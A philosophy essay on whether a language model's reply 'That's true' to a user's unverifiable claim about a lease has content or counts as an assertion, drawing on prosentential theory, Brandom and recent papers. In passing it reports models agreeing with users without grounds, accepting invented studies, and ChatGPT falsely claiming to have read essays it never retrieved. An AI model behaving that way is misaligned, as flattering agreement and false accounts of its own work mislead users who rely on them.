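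Prosentential theorists reach the same verdict about the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which has only itself as an antecedent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to trying to inherit one's own wealth. Dorothy Grover gave the classic version of this answer in 1977. According to the Diversity Reading List's *Grover, Dorothy. Inheritors and Paradox*, the trouble is that no antecedent in the chain states a proposition.

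This diagnosis covers sentences that aren't paradoxical. Suppose two chatbots review each other's work, and each writes only "Everything the other reviewer wrote is true." This creates no contradiction, but neither review has any content of its own for the other to inherit. In the Harcourt case, the chain stops rather than going in a circle.

Anyone who reads the liar sentence can see that it refers to itself, but nobody can tell from the words "What the Harcourt study found is true" whether there was a study. A speaker can therefore be convinced they have said something when they haven't. If a real Harcourt had published a study in 2019, the model could have produced the same sentence, and it would have had content.

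A prosentential theorist who holds that the liar sentence has no content also can't meaningfully say that it isn't true, because "The liar sentence is not true" is a negated prosentence whose antecedent is the liar sentence, so it has no content either. The theorist can instead say "The liar sentence has no content", but a critic can then produce "This sentence is false or has no content", which seems to be right if it has no content. Grover later argued that such sentences need not worry speakers of natural languages. According to the Diversity Reading List's *Grover, Dorothy. How Significant is the Liar?*, her argument is that sentences in a natural language can have the form of a proof without expressing any inference, so nobody has really derived a contradiction. The problem is easier to avoid with invented studies, because the model can say "There is no such study", which has content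 and is what the user needs to know.

An antecedent can also be nonsense. Arena, a site that compares models, reports results from BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions that use real terms from fields such as law and physics but make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 rejected 48% and GPT-4o-mini 2%. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the replies and agreed only about 80% of the time, so small differences mean little, but the range is too wide for the grading to explain. When a model accepts a nonsensical question, its reply may have no more content than the question.

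### Did the model say nothing, or something false?

It is hard to believe that the model said nothing about the Harcourt study. If the user cited the study in a letter to the landlord, found out that it doesn't exist, and complained that the model had vouched for it, replying that the model hadn't said anything would be a poor defence.

Grover and colleagues translate sentences containing "true" in several ways, which give different results when there is no source. In the table, ∃*p* means "there is a *p* such that".

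| Translation of "What the Harcourt study found is true" | Sentence they translate this way | Result if there is no study |
|---|---|---|
| ∀*p* (if the study found that *p*, then *p*) | "Everything John says is true" | True, because the "if" part is false in every instance |
| ∀*p* (the study found that *p* / *p*) | "What John said is true" | Nothing asserted |
| ∃*p* (the study found that *p* and nothing else, and *p*) | "Goldbach's conjecture is true" | False |

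Hardly anyone would accept that the model's reply was true. It is more attractive to call it false. Bertrand Russell called "The present king of France is bald" false because he took it to mean, in part, that France has a king. If the model's reply likewise means, in part, that there was a Harcourt study, the user can fairly object, "That's false, there's no such study."

But if the user says only "What the Harcourt study found is false", the user makes the same mistake as the model by accepting that there was a study with findings. P. F. Strawson raised this kind of objection to Russell, arguing that someone who calls the king of France bald takes for granted that there is a king, and that if there isn't one, the question of whether he is bald doesn't arise. The verdict "false" also weakens the claim that a prosentence says no more than its antecedent, since the reply would now include a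 claim that a study exists.

It seems best to separate what the model's reply asserted from what it presupposed. The reply asserted nothing about housing, because there were no findings to give it content. But it falsely presupposed that the study existed, much as the speaker in the roof example presupposed that a surveyor had condemned the roof. The user's complaint is about this presupposition, and it can be justified even though the reply asserted nothing about housing.

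Many ordinary exchanges don't raise the problem. A user is more likely to write, "A 2019 study by Harcourt found that most tenants never read their lease." If the model answers "That's true", the reply has an antecedent, the user's sentence. The reply means that Harcourt's study found this, so it is false. The only difficulty is that "that" might instead pick up the smaller claim that most tenants never read their lease, which could be true regardless of what Harcourt found.

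Invented citations affect how models treat the smaller claim. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims, each with a real citation, an invented one or none. Invented citations raised the models' error rates on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, three models made fewer errors with an invented citation and three made more. Real citations also raised error rates on true claims in six of the seven models, so models noticing the fake source and rejecting the true claim along with it can't fully explain the effect.

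### How often models go along with invented things

The wording "what the Harcourt study found" takes the study's existence for granted, and a model might handle it worse than a direct question about whether there is such a study. Jung and Gonen (2026) tested something close to this in *PhantomBench*. They combined parts of real expressions into 62,411 new ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Dock Hill miners' strike", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. In some questions they asked whether the thing existed, and in others they asked what the expression meant, or when or where the thing originated. They counted any answer that did not decline the question as an error.

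Gemini 3.6 Flash made errors on 6.3% of questions about whether an invented term existed, but on 41.6% of questions about what such a term meant. For invented names of events, works and places, the figures were 9.0% and 30.8%. Llama 3.1 8B did not follow this pattern. It made errors on 14.3% of questions about whether terms existed and only 0.9% of questions about when they originated. Jung and Gonen suggest that open-ended questions may be harder because they allow a wider range of plausible answers. The models were explaining invented things, not calling claims true, so these figures are only an indirect guide to how often a model would endorse an invented study.

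Outright agreement can be much rarer. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that no model agreed with a false premise in more than 8.3% of replies (5 of 60) in any condition, and in most conditions the rate was 3% or less. The same models never invented an answer in 5,760 replies to questions about facts the prompt had left out. The difference from Jung and Gonen's results may be partly because a model can go along with a false premise by answering the question, without saying that the premise is true.

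Search tools can help with invented studies. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for small research groups, reports a test in which models with web search were given 100 references to papers that did not exist. Two of the models correctly declined to cite the paper in 98 and 100 cases, and another did so in 72. Finding nothing is evidence that a study doesn't exist if the search should have found it, but failing to find a user's lease on the web is no evidence about whether the lease has a break clause.

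## Whether a model's words can take over the content of someone else's claim

Suppose the user writes "My March lease has no break clause" in wet sand, and an ant crawling below it leaves a trail in the shape of "That's true." Nobody would think the ant had said anything about the lease, even though the trail looks like a prosentence and has an antecedent just above it. Some philosophers think a language model's reply means no more than the ant's trail. If they are right, the reply isn't really a prosentence, so it takes over nothing from the user's claim.

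### The argument that models' words mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that what language models produce has no literal meaning. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

Cases of ambiguity support the first premise. Sita sees something in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false, although the other reading would make her sentence true. What she said therefore seems to depend on which kind of bat she had in mind. Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was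 wearing her red glasses," either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. If only the speaker's intention can settle these ambiguities, a model with no intentions would say nothing definite by producing these sentences.

These examples show at most that a speaker's intentions determine which of the words' existing meanings is in use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to all words by pointing out that sounds and marks get their meanings only from conventions. These vary from place to place, so a speaker has to be using one set of conventions and not another. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Toronto but could be about a car in London. Since speakers rarely think about any of this, the intentions can be implicit. Roughly, Sita implicitly intends to say that an animal is stuck in the window if she speaks because she thinks one is stuck there.

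According to the second premise, models lack even implicit intentions. Developers train them to predict tokens, and the same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans instead of text, with nothing in the network to mark the difference. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and puts the memory into words. On this account, a model has only information about which tokens tend to follow others.

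One part of this argument is wrong about current models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whichever kind of bat the text is about, but that is true only of the first step. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain that the network then adjusts each vector to fit the surrounding words, so "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" gets a different vector from "racket" near "din" and "banging".

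Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have a thought experiment that doesn't depend on this detail. They describe a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and whose writings happen to show the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on their writings would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. Its workings therefore seem sensitive to the patterns and not to the meanings.

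But a photocopier would also work identically in both communities, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, is meaningful because the copier preserves what Carson meant. So the thought experiment can't show by itself that a model's output lacks meaning. The more important difference is that a model, unlike a photocopier, puts together sentences that nobody has written before.

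If models' words mean nothing, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye propose that readers in effect pretend that a competent speaker produced the words, which gives the words an "ersatz meaning". Mallory, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, similarly holds that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless but have a meaning within a kind of make-believe. A user who joined in the pretence would still take "That's true" as agreement, and would be misled just as badly if the lease did have a break clause.

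### Meaning from the designers

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts that purposes matter, but says the relevant ones are those of the people who built the model. Its author imagines sharing an email account with a son also named Samuel. A message from the bank beginning "Message for SAMUEL" refers to only one of them, though nobody at the bank was thinking of either. The standing purposes of the bank and its customers are enough to determine which one. Similarly, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth because its makers designed it to do so. The designers of ChatGPT wanted it to produce true and relevant answers, and they largely succeeded, so the author concludes that its sentences can be true or false.

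The essay rejects another explanation, from the philosopher Steffen Koch, that a model inherits the reference of names from its training texts. People inherit reference from each other in this way. For example, someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein, because they got the name from people who were referring to him. The essay's objection is that training uses the texts as data about sequences of words, not as sentences about anyone, much as a researcher might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books are about.

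Stone and Stojnić doubt that designers' intentions can determine what a model's words refer to. Somebody at the bank planned the message to Samuel, but nobody at OpenAI decided that a particular reply should contain the words "those pieces" or decided what those words should refer to.

This objection seems weaker for "That's true". Designers do intend a model's replies to address what the user has written, and that general intention could cover "that" in any conversation. A bank can likewise use "you" in a form letter to address customers whom none of its staff have met. The designers also intended the replies to be true, and nothing in the model's design ensures this in the lease example. But the reply may still have content, just as a thermostat with a broken sensor displays the wrong temperature but still displays a temperature.

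### Meaning from the language

Stone and Stojnić themselves reject the first premise, for human speakers as well as models. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but slips and says "Rats belong to the family felidae." They have said something false, not meaningless, even though they never intended to use the word "rats". Or suppose a doctor means to text "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but sends it to a nurse, who tests a patient at four. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

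On this view, the conventions of a language determine what its words mean, and which word someone has used depends on the process that selected it and on the word's history. It follows that Sita's sentence was false, because she selected the word for the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view has the same implication, so her case gives no reason to prefer one view over the other.

The slips don't settle the question either. Both the speaker and the doctor intended to speak English and to say something. Their mistakes show that a sentence can mean something its speaker didn't intend, but not that it can have meaning when whatever produced it has no intentions. A better comparison is with a chess program, whose moves count as chess moves although it doesn't intend to follow the rules. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that people merely treat them as moves. That is hard to believe about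 chess, where making a move seems to require only producing it in accordance with the rules. But the two sides disagree about whether meaningful language requires something more.

The part of Stone and Stojnić's account most useful to a prosentential theorist is their argument that conventions, not intentions, settle what a pronoun refers to. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find this odd because they take "her" to be a mistaken way of referring to Reagan. Yet Thatcher would make sense as the referent, and listeners who were only trying to work out the speaker's intention would choose her. Stone and Stojnić conclude that when two clauses are parallel, a rule of English matches a pronoun in the object position with the object of the earlier clause. If a similar rule connects "That's true" with the claim just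 made, the model's reply could take up the user's claim without anyone intending it to.

Stone and Stojnić also argue that critics of chatbots need the chatbots' sentences to have meaning. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to some essays. It called one of them "a stunning piece" and later claimed to be reading "every word", although it had not retrieved the texts. The obvious complaint is that this claim was false, but only something meaningful can be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that it was false within the pretence. Stone and Stojnić add that the sentence can have a meaning without ChatGPT itself having asserted anything.

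Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, similarly concludes that a system could produce meaningful sentences even if it had no meaningful mental states, because linguistic meaning depends on a language that already exists.

### Meaning from inference

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's theory of meaning to language models. According to Brandom, a sentence gets its meaning from what supports it, what follows from it and what it rules out. For example, "The lease has no break clause" supports "You can't leave early without the landlord's agreement". Models learn many such connections from text without anyone programming a rule for each one.

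Arai and Tsugawa look for anaphora in attention, the mechanism by which a network uses some tokens when it processes others. They show that when an older model, BERT, processes "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy," one of its components links "it" strongly to "that" and "pig". This is roughly the kind of connection that a prosentence would need. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from one sentence and one component, and a link between two tokens may involve much less than one taking over the other's content.

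Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to any theory of this sort. People can infer each of two claims from "A and B", and "A and B" from the two claims together. An electrical circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on has the same pattern, but the circuit doesn't mean anything by it. Followers of Brandom can answer that reasoning also involves norms, because speakers can reason incorrectly and others can hold them to account for it.

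Arai and Tsugawa find norms in the human feedback that models receive in training, and propose a consensus theory of truth for models, on which the correctness of a model's sentences rests on this feedback. The lease example poses a serious problem for this theory, because raters who had never seen the lease might well prefer "That's true." If their preference made the reply true, then by the equivalence schema the lease would have no break clause, even if the document contained one. Brandom tries to avoid such results by distinguishing what people treat as correct from what is correct. An inferentialist about models can do the same and drop the consensus theory. Inference could still explain what "break clause" means, but whether the lease has one would depend on the document.

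Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, takes a more conciliatory position, using Huw Price's distinction between representations that track the environment, as a fuel gauge tracks the level of fuel, and those that have a role in reasoning. Leighton thinks models' words clearly represent in the second way. In Leighton's view, it depends on one's theory of meaning whether they also represent the world as human language does. Meaning may require only that people take up the words and use them, or it may also require intentions or suitable causal links.

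The lease reply has a role in reasoning, because it supports further claims about what the user must pay. But it tracks the lease much less reliably than a fuel gauge tracks fuel, since the user could misremember the lease and get the same reply. If the user has read the lease carefully, the user's own sentence does track the lease, and the model's agreement may then track it indirectly.

### What a prosentence needs from the model

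Most of these replies are meant to show that models' words are meaningful in general. A prosentential theorist may not need to show that much. If the model writes "Your March lease has no break clause," every word in that sentence, including "lease" and "break clause", needs to have a meaning in the model's output. But when the model replies "That's true" to a user's claim, the user has already supplied the whole content, and the reply only has to take it over.

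Hattiangadi and Schoubye seem to allow that a model's words can take their content from someone else's. They hold that when a model produces the word "tall", nothing settles what it counts as tall, but they make an exception for cases where it is "piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt". They also describe Sita overhearing a sentence about a bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant. When she later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window," her word "bat" means whatever the first speaker meant by it. Perhaps a model can borrow the content of a whole sentence in the same way.

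However, they think borrowing requires an intention too. They quote Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. This person doesn't refer to the emperor, because they don't intend to use the name as others have. If a model can't have any intentions about meaning, it can't intend to defer to the user. The prosentential theory therefore narrows the dispute to whether an intention has to connect "that's true" with the user's claim, or whether a rule of English or the designers' general purposes would be enough.

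A useful comparison is the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that responds to questions by floating one of twenty printed messages up to a window. If a user asks it whether the lease lacks a break clause, it might show "It is certain." The words are English, the makers chose them to serve as answers, and the user's question supplies a claim. But the ball could have shown the same message whatever the user had asked. Stone and Stojnić would have grounds for denying that it has given an answer, because they require output both to consist of words with the right history and to fit into an organised conversation.

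A model does much better by this standard. If the user asks "What's true?", it can reply "That your lease has no break clause." If the user then says "Sorry, I meant my old lease," the model can change its answer to match. These replies are what one would expect if "that" had picked up the user's claim, and neither the ball nor the ant can produce anything like them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still regard the replies as more strings without meaning.

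### The latecomer and the German sentence

Prosentential theorists give examples of people who borrow content they could not have supplied themselves. Brandom describes a latecomer who joins a conversation without knowing who the others are discussing. Suppose she hears "He resigned this morning" and says "He'll regret it by Friday." If the others are discussing the finance minister, she has made a definite claim about him, even though she can't say who "he" is. Her claim is false if he doesn't regret resigning by Friday.

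The other example is the person who knows no German but calls "Schnee ist weiss" true on the authority of a German friend, Fritz. On the prosentential theory, this person has said that snow is white. The speakers in Grover and colleagues' own examples know some German. One isn't sure how to translate the sentence, and another, who doesn't know German grammar, says it "must be true" because Fritz said so.

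These examples show that speakers can take over content they don't grasp. They therefore answer the objection that the model can't take over the user's claim because it doesn't really know what a lease is.

But the latecomer and the person who trusts Fritz both already speak a language. The latecomer knows what it is to talk about a man, and she could ask "Who?" and understand the answer. The person who trusts Fritz understands "true" and could find a translator. Each is missing one piece of knowledge but is competent with nearly everything else they say. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection applies to all of the model's words, including "that" and "true", and neither example shows that someone with no meaningful words of their own could take over the content of another person's claim.

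A closer comparison might be a tourist who has picked up the sounds "Das stimmt" ("That's right") from a film, without realising they are words, and happens to make them just after Fritz says that snow is white. Fritz will hear this as agreement. Most people would probably deny that the tourist has agreed with him, even if they accept that the words, in that setting, mean that snow is white.

In another respect, the model is better placed than any of these people. The latecomer missed the start of the conversation, and the others can't properly understand the German, but the model has the user's whole sentence and can work out much of what follows from it. The latecomer and the German sentence are therefore poor analogies for the model.

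### Why anaphora presupposes content

Brandom explains where content comes from with the separate theory about inference that Arai and Tsugawa apply to models, not with anaphora. A chain of prosentences has no content unless it ends in a sentence that gets its content in some other way, which is why the two chatbots' reviews that only endorse each other have none. Brandom therefore thinks that philosophers who accept the anaphoric account of "true" can't explain what sentences mean by saying when they are true. That explanation would be circular, because the account of "true" takes meaning for granted.

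Prosentential theorists can say that if "That's true" works as a prosentence in the model's reply, its content is the user's claim, but their theory doesn't show that it works as one. Someone could accept the theory and still agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that the reply means nothing. Refuting Hattiangadi and Schoubye wouldn't be evidence for the prosentential theory either, because Båve's rival account, on which "that" refers to the proposition the user expressed, also requires the model's words to have meaning.

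A model's "That's true" cannot take its content from the user's sentence when its antecedent is the model's own sentence. Suppose the user asks whether the lease has a break clause, the model answers "It has none", the user asks "Is that true?" and the model answers "Yes, that's true." If the model's first answer had no content, its second has nothing to take over. The user's question would seem to have no content either, although the user is a competent speaker asking a sensible question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the user has given the first answer an ersatz meaning and is asking about that, just as someone who found "It will rain" in an ant's trail could ask "Is that true?" and then look at the sky.

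## Whether a model that agrees has asserted anything

Suppose the model's "That's true" takes on the content of the user's claim, that the March lease has no break clause. An actor can speak a line with the same content without committing himself to anything about a lease. The model's reply might likewise have exactly the content that the prosentential theory gives it without being an assertion.

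### Whether a prosentence takes over force as well

Grover and colleagues considered whether a prosentence takes on its antecedent's force as well as its content, but did not settle the question. In their example, John asks Mary for a truism and she offers "Right is right." When John asks Fred for one, Fred nods towards Mary and says "That." Grover and colleagues read Fred's "that" as an unusual prosentence with the content of Mary's sentence. Mary and Fred both present a sentence without asserting it, so Fred seems to copy what Mary is doing as well as what she says.

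This no longer holds if the story changes slightly. If Mary says "Right is right" in the middle of an argument, she is asserting it, but Fred can point to her and say "That" merely to give an example. In another exchange, John asks for an example of an asinine statement and Fred offers "Whales aren't fish." When John objects, "But that's true," he asserts what Fred only gave as an example.

Grover and colleagues wondered whether speakers who use "That's true" are always asserting something, and said the question needed more work. A speaker who says "If that's true, ..." isn't asserting that it is true, and sometimes the phrase isn't an assertion even when it stands alone. A user might ask a model to write a scene in which a nervous tenant agrees with everything the landlord says, or to give an example of a two-word reply that expresses agreement. The model could write "That's true" in either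 case, and nobody would think it had vouched for anything.

The force of a reply therefore depends on what someone is using it to do, which neither the antecedent nor the words "That's true" determines. The user asserted something about the lease, but it doesn't follow that the model did.

### Agreement as an act

Brandom explains that Strawson's view of "That's true" as a way of agreeing is modeled on "I promise". Someone who says "I promise to pay on Friday" is making a promise, not describing one. Likewise, on this view, "true" marks the force of a remark and adds nothing to its content.

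If calling a claim true is just endorsing it, that explains why asserting "It is true that the lease has no break clause" has the same force as asserting "The lease has no break clause." Anyone who holds that "true" stands for a property must also explain why ascribing that property to a claim always amounts to making the claim.

But as Brandom warns, sentences can have the same force and differ in content. Someone who asserts "I claim that the lease has no break clause" takes on much the same commitment as someone who asserts that the lease has none. The difference in content shows when each sentence is put after "if". "If the lease has no break clause, you must pay until March" makes the rent depend on the lease, whereas "If I claim that the lease has no break clause, you must pay until March" makes it depend on what the speaker says. "If it is true that the lease has no break clause" also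 makes the rent depend on the lease, which supports Brandom's objection that "true" contributes to content even where nobody is endorsing anything.

If models can't endorse anything, a model's "That's true" would be empty on a purely performative account. On the prosentential theory, it could still have content, and a user could still find out that the content was false.

Strawson's own position in 1950 was more moderate. In a passage that Grover and colleagues quote, he says that people who use "true" do assert something about the world, and that they "may also be granting, denying, confirming, etc." Prosentential theorists can accept this, because on their view the antecedent supplies the content and the speaker does something further with it, such as confirming it.

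A model that answers "That's true" may be granting a claim or confirming it, and only confirming it requires evidence beyond the user's word. Suppose the user writes, "My lease has no break clause, so how can I leave early?" If the model answers, "That's true, so you would need the landlord's agreement," it may only be granting the premise to get to the question. But if the user writes, "I think my lease has no break clause. Is that right?" and the model answers, "That's true," the user will take this as confirmation. Since the same words serve for both, a user can easily mistake one for the other.

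Models also often write "You're right", which makes the mistake easier. Grover and colleagues distinguish "That is right" from "That is true" using the example of a child who counts the blocks on the floor and says there are fifteen. An adult who replies "That is right" is saying that the child counted correctly. To praise the child's counting in this way, the adult needs to know how many blocks there are.

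### What a speaker takes on by asserting

Brandom (2019), in *Asserting*, explains assertion without relying on "true". A speaker who asserts a claim both licenses others to repeat it or draw conclusions from it and takes on the responsibility to justify it if anyone challenges it.

Brandom compares the licence to a theatre ticket, which lets its holder take a seat that would otherwise be wrong to take. Suppose a solicitor tells a tenant that the lease has no break clause. The tenant can now repeat this to a flatmate. If the flatmate asks how the tenant knows, "My solicitor told me" is an adequate answer, and any further challenge should go to the solicitor. If the solicitor can't justify the claim, the licence lapses, and the tenant has to find other support for the claim or stop repeating it.

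An assertion counts as legitimate until somebody challenges it, and a challenge can itself be inappropriate, for instance when the speaker is reporting what is plainly in front of them. Labinaz (2018), in *Brandom's deontic scorekeeping model and the assertive family*, lists the acceptable responses to a challenge: speakers can give reasons, defer to another person, or appeal to their own reliable perception. The solicitor with the lease on the desk can point to the page.

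Brandom allows for "bare assertions", which speakers make without accepting any duty to justify them. Examples include the Pope's formal pronouncements on faith and people's sincere reports about themselves, such as a user's report that a tooth aches. But Brandom thinks bare assertions are possible only because most assertions do carry that duty, and a claim about what is in a document clearly carries it.

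An older kind of account, going back to C. S. Peirce, holds roughly that asserting something makes the speaker liable to a penalty if it is false. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, compares this kind of account with Brandom's and finds Brandom's more defensible. If the lease has no break clause, a speaker who guessed correctly faces no penalty on the older account. On Brandom's, the user can still ask "How do you know?", and the speaker has to answer.

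Labinaz objects that Brandom's account has no place for acts weaker than full assertion, such as saying "Perhaps there is now a chance" or "I guess". These acts commit the speaker to something, but to less than an assertion does. Brandom offers only assertion and a few moves that depend on it, such as challenging and deferring. Granting a premise seems to be another weaker act. A defender of the model might say that its "That's true" only granted a premise, and that it never undertook to justify anything. That defence is fair in the exchange about how to leave early, but it is not available when the user has asked for confirmation.

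### Authority that comes back to the user

Suppose the user asks for confirmation, the model replies, "That's true," and the user asks, "How do you know?" The model can't point to the page. It can say how common break clauses are, but that doesn't settle what this lease says. It can defer to someone else, but only the user has told it anything about the lease.

If someone else asked the model to justify the claim, it could properly defer to the user, whose assertion licensed it to rely on the claim. Suppose the user has the model write to a storage company that the move can't happen before March because the lease has no break clause. The company can take up any doubts with the user. But if the user asks and the model answers "You told me", it sends the challenge back to the person who made it. The model's agreement adds nothing to whatever authority the user already had, as a tenant, about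 the lease.

The circle is harder to see once other people are involved. The user might tell a flatmate, "I checked with the assistant, and it's true." The flatmate now seems to have two sources, but the assistant can only refer anyone who asks for its grounds back to the user. Wittgenstein imagined someone who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure its reports are true. The flatmate is in a similar position, except that the user and the assistant look like separate sources.

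Suppose 1,000 users tell a model that their lease has no break clause, and 950 are right and 50 are mistaken. The model can't check the leases, so it agrees equally often with both groups, say 90% of the time. Suppose also that a solicitor who reads every lease confirms 98% of the correct claims and, through carelessness, 2% of the mistaken ones.

| Who answers "That's true" | Correct users who hear it | Mistaken users who hear it | Chance that a user who hears it is right |
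|---|---|---|---|
| Model with only the user's word | 855 of 950 | 45 of 50 | 95% |
| Model that picks up some clues | 855 of 950 | 30 of 50 | 96.6% |
| Solicitor who has read the lease | 931 of 950 | 1 of 50 | 99.9% |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which tells people how to revise their odds on a claim when they get new evidence:

*odds after the reply = odds before the reply × (how often correct users get this reply ÷ how often mistaken users get it)*

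The odds that the user is right start at 950 to 50, or 19 to 1. The model with only the user's word agrees with 90% of users who are right and 90% of users who are wrong. The fraction is therefore 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, and the odds stay at 19 to 1. They would also stay there if the model agreed with everyone or with almost no one, as long as it agreed equally often with both groups.

The model can still reasonably rely on the claim. A 95% chance that it is true is good enough for explaining how to ask a landlord to end a lease early, though perhaps not for turning down a new job that starts in January. But the user shouldn't become more confident because the model agreed. A user who goes from 95% to 99% confidence after reading "That's true" expects to be wrong in one case out of 100, but will be wrong in about five.

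The flatmate can make a bigger mistake. Suppose the flatmate starts out thinking a break clause is as likely as not, and the user's word moves the odds to 19 to 1 against there being one. If the flatmate then counts the model as another independent, equally reliable witness, the odds become 19 × 19, or 361 to 1. The flatmate now thinks the chance of error is about 0.3%, when it is still 5%.

The middle row of the table shows a limit to this argument. The user may have mentioned earlier that the landlord offered "a way out after six months". A model that used this clue might agree less often with mistaken users than with correct ones. Its agreement would then be informative, even to the user, who may have missed the significance of the landlord's remark. But this works only if the model will disagree with users. Training that rewards agreement regardless of the clues brings the two rates closer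 together and makes the reply less informative.

*Saying More Than They Know*, a 2026 paper that also draws on Brandom, raises the concern that readers will use claims that go beyond a speaker's entitlement as premises. The user tells the flatmate, the flatmate turns down a sublet, and nobody goes back to the model to ask for its grounds.

### Whether a speaker needs something to lose

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the model can commit itself to something. *The Polite Liar* (2025) accepts this assumption. In its example, a model says "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to anyone's calendar. According to the paper, the model has asserted that the meeting is at three and presented itself as being in a position to know. On this view, the reply about the lease would likewise be an assertion the model had no right to make.

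Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, deny that current models can assert anything. They require that an asserter's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. A network that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Developers can train a model further to give correct answers, or answers that its sources support, and it can then meet the first requirement, but the people it deals with still cannot sanction it.

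"That's true" may not meet the requirement about function. If raters rewarded agreement about private facts because it was pleasant, and could not check the facts, the function of such replies may be to please people. The same model's replies could have a descriptive function when it answers a question about chemistry but not when it agrees with a user about a lease.

Butlin and Viebahn give three conditions for the requirement about sanctions: people must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. They accept that people can keep track of a model's reliability, and that training on human ratings may make some models sensitive to it. But they doubt that a model has interests that losing credibility could damage.

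They defend the last condition with an imaginary thermometer that has a button for people to press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds, but it seems absurd to say that they have sanctioned it, or that it was asserting anything about the temperature. Schlangen (2025), a linguist at the University of Potsdam, similarly argues that, more generally, something was never a commitment if breaking it can't have consequences.

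The consequences may not have to be bad for the speaker. In *Asserting*, Brandom holds that when a speaker fails to justify a claim, other people lose their licence to rely on it. That can happen to a model's claims. A user who discovers a break clause will stop relying on the earlier reply and may distrust the next one. A dying witness who doesn't care what anyone thinks also seems able to assert things. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that even this witness, unlike a thermometer, cares about something.

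Others who draw on Brandom think models lack more than a stake in the outcome. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), people can treat a model's output as a claim and keep track of what follows from it, but asserting requires taking part in a practice where each side holds the other to account. Models seem capable of part of this practice, since they can point out a contradiction in what a user has said or ask for a source. It is harder to find anyone to hold to account when the conversation goes wrong. Leighton similarly holds that models are sensitive to norms but not responsible under them, and worries that people who confuse the two will create an "accountability gap".

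In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau draws on Brandom to argue that philosophers have focused too much on whether models' words refer to things. A model could refer successfully and still produce claims that are false or unstable. In the lease example, "the lease" might pick out the right document, and the model might still say "That's true" today and the opposite tomorrow if the user's recollection changed. The change would be reasonable, since the model had only the user's word to go on. But a solicitor who confirmed the claim and then reversed the advice so easily would be expected to explain why.

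### Toddlers, clocks and props

Williams and Bayne (2024) think in *Chatting with Bots* that there are strong arguments both for and against the view that language models make assertions. On one side, models give information that people use, and they shift between stating, asking, warning and telling stories. When challenged about a claim, they often defend, explain or withdraw it, as people do. On the other side, it is doubtful whether models fully understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what their listeners think, or can be subject to the norms of assertion in the way Butlin and Viebahn require. Denying outright that models assert doesn't explain why they seem to, and saying that they do leaves the objections unanswered.

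Williams and Bayne propose that assertion comes in degrees. When someone asks a toddler about her day and she says "zoo!", she is doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo. But she may only half understand the word, and she has no reputation for reliability to protect. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, by analogy with a child who takes a few unsteady steps but can't quite walk yet. They argue that models are proto-asserters too, though with different strengths from a toddler's. In response to Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer example, they point out that a thermometer can't explain its readings or do anything other than give them. If it could, crediting it with some form of assertion would seem less absurd.

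Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, think that asserting, promising and betting are things that someone either does or doesn't do, so there can be no partial assertions. It is odd to say that someone has partly bet £10. But we are used to children having partial understanding and partial responsibility, and one advantage of allowing partial assertions is that today's models can count as closer to asserting than those of 2024 if they have more of the relevant abilities.

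On this view, the model's "That's true" is partly an assertion, and a user can test how far it is one by asking "How do you know?" If the model answers "Only because you told me," it has at least given an honest account of its grounds. However, parents know to allow for a toddler's limits and can hear them in her speech, while the model's reply looks just like a competent adult's.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that models can't make assertions because they lack discursive respect, which is a disposition to take account of what the other person wants from a conversation and act accordingly. People who successfully assert something pass on knowledge by cooperating in this way. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who receives such respect ought to return it. A person who walks off while a friend is in mid-sentence owes the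 friend an explanation or an apology, but a user who closes the browser tab while a model is replying owes it nothing. Almotahari concludes that the model had no discursive respect for the user to return.

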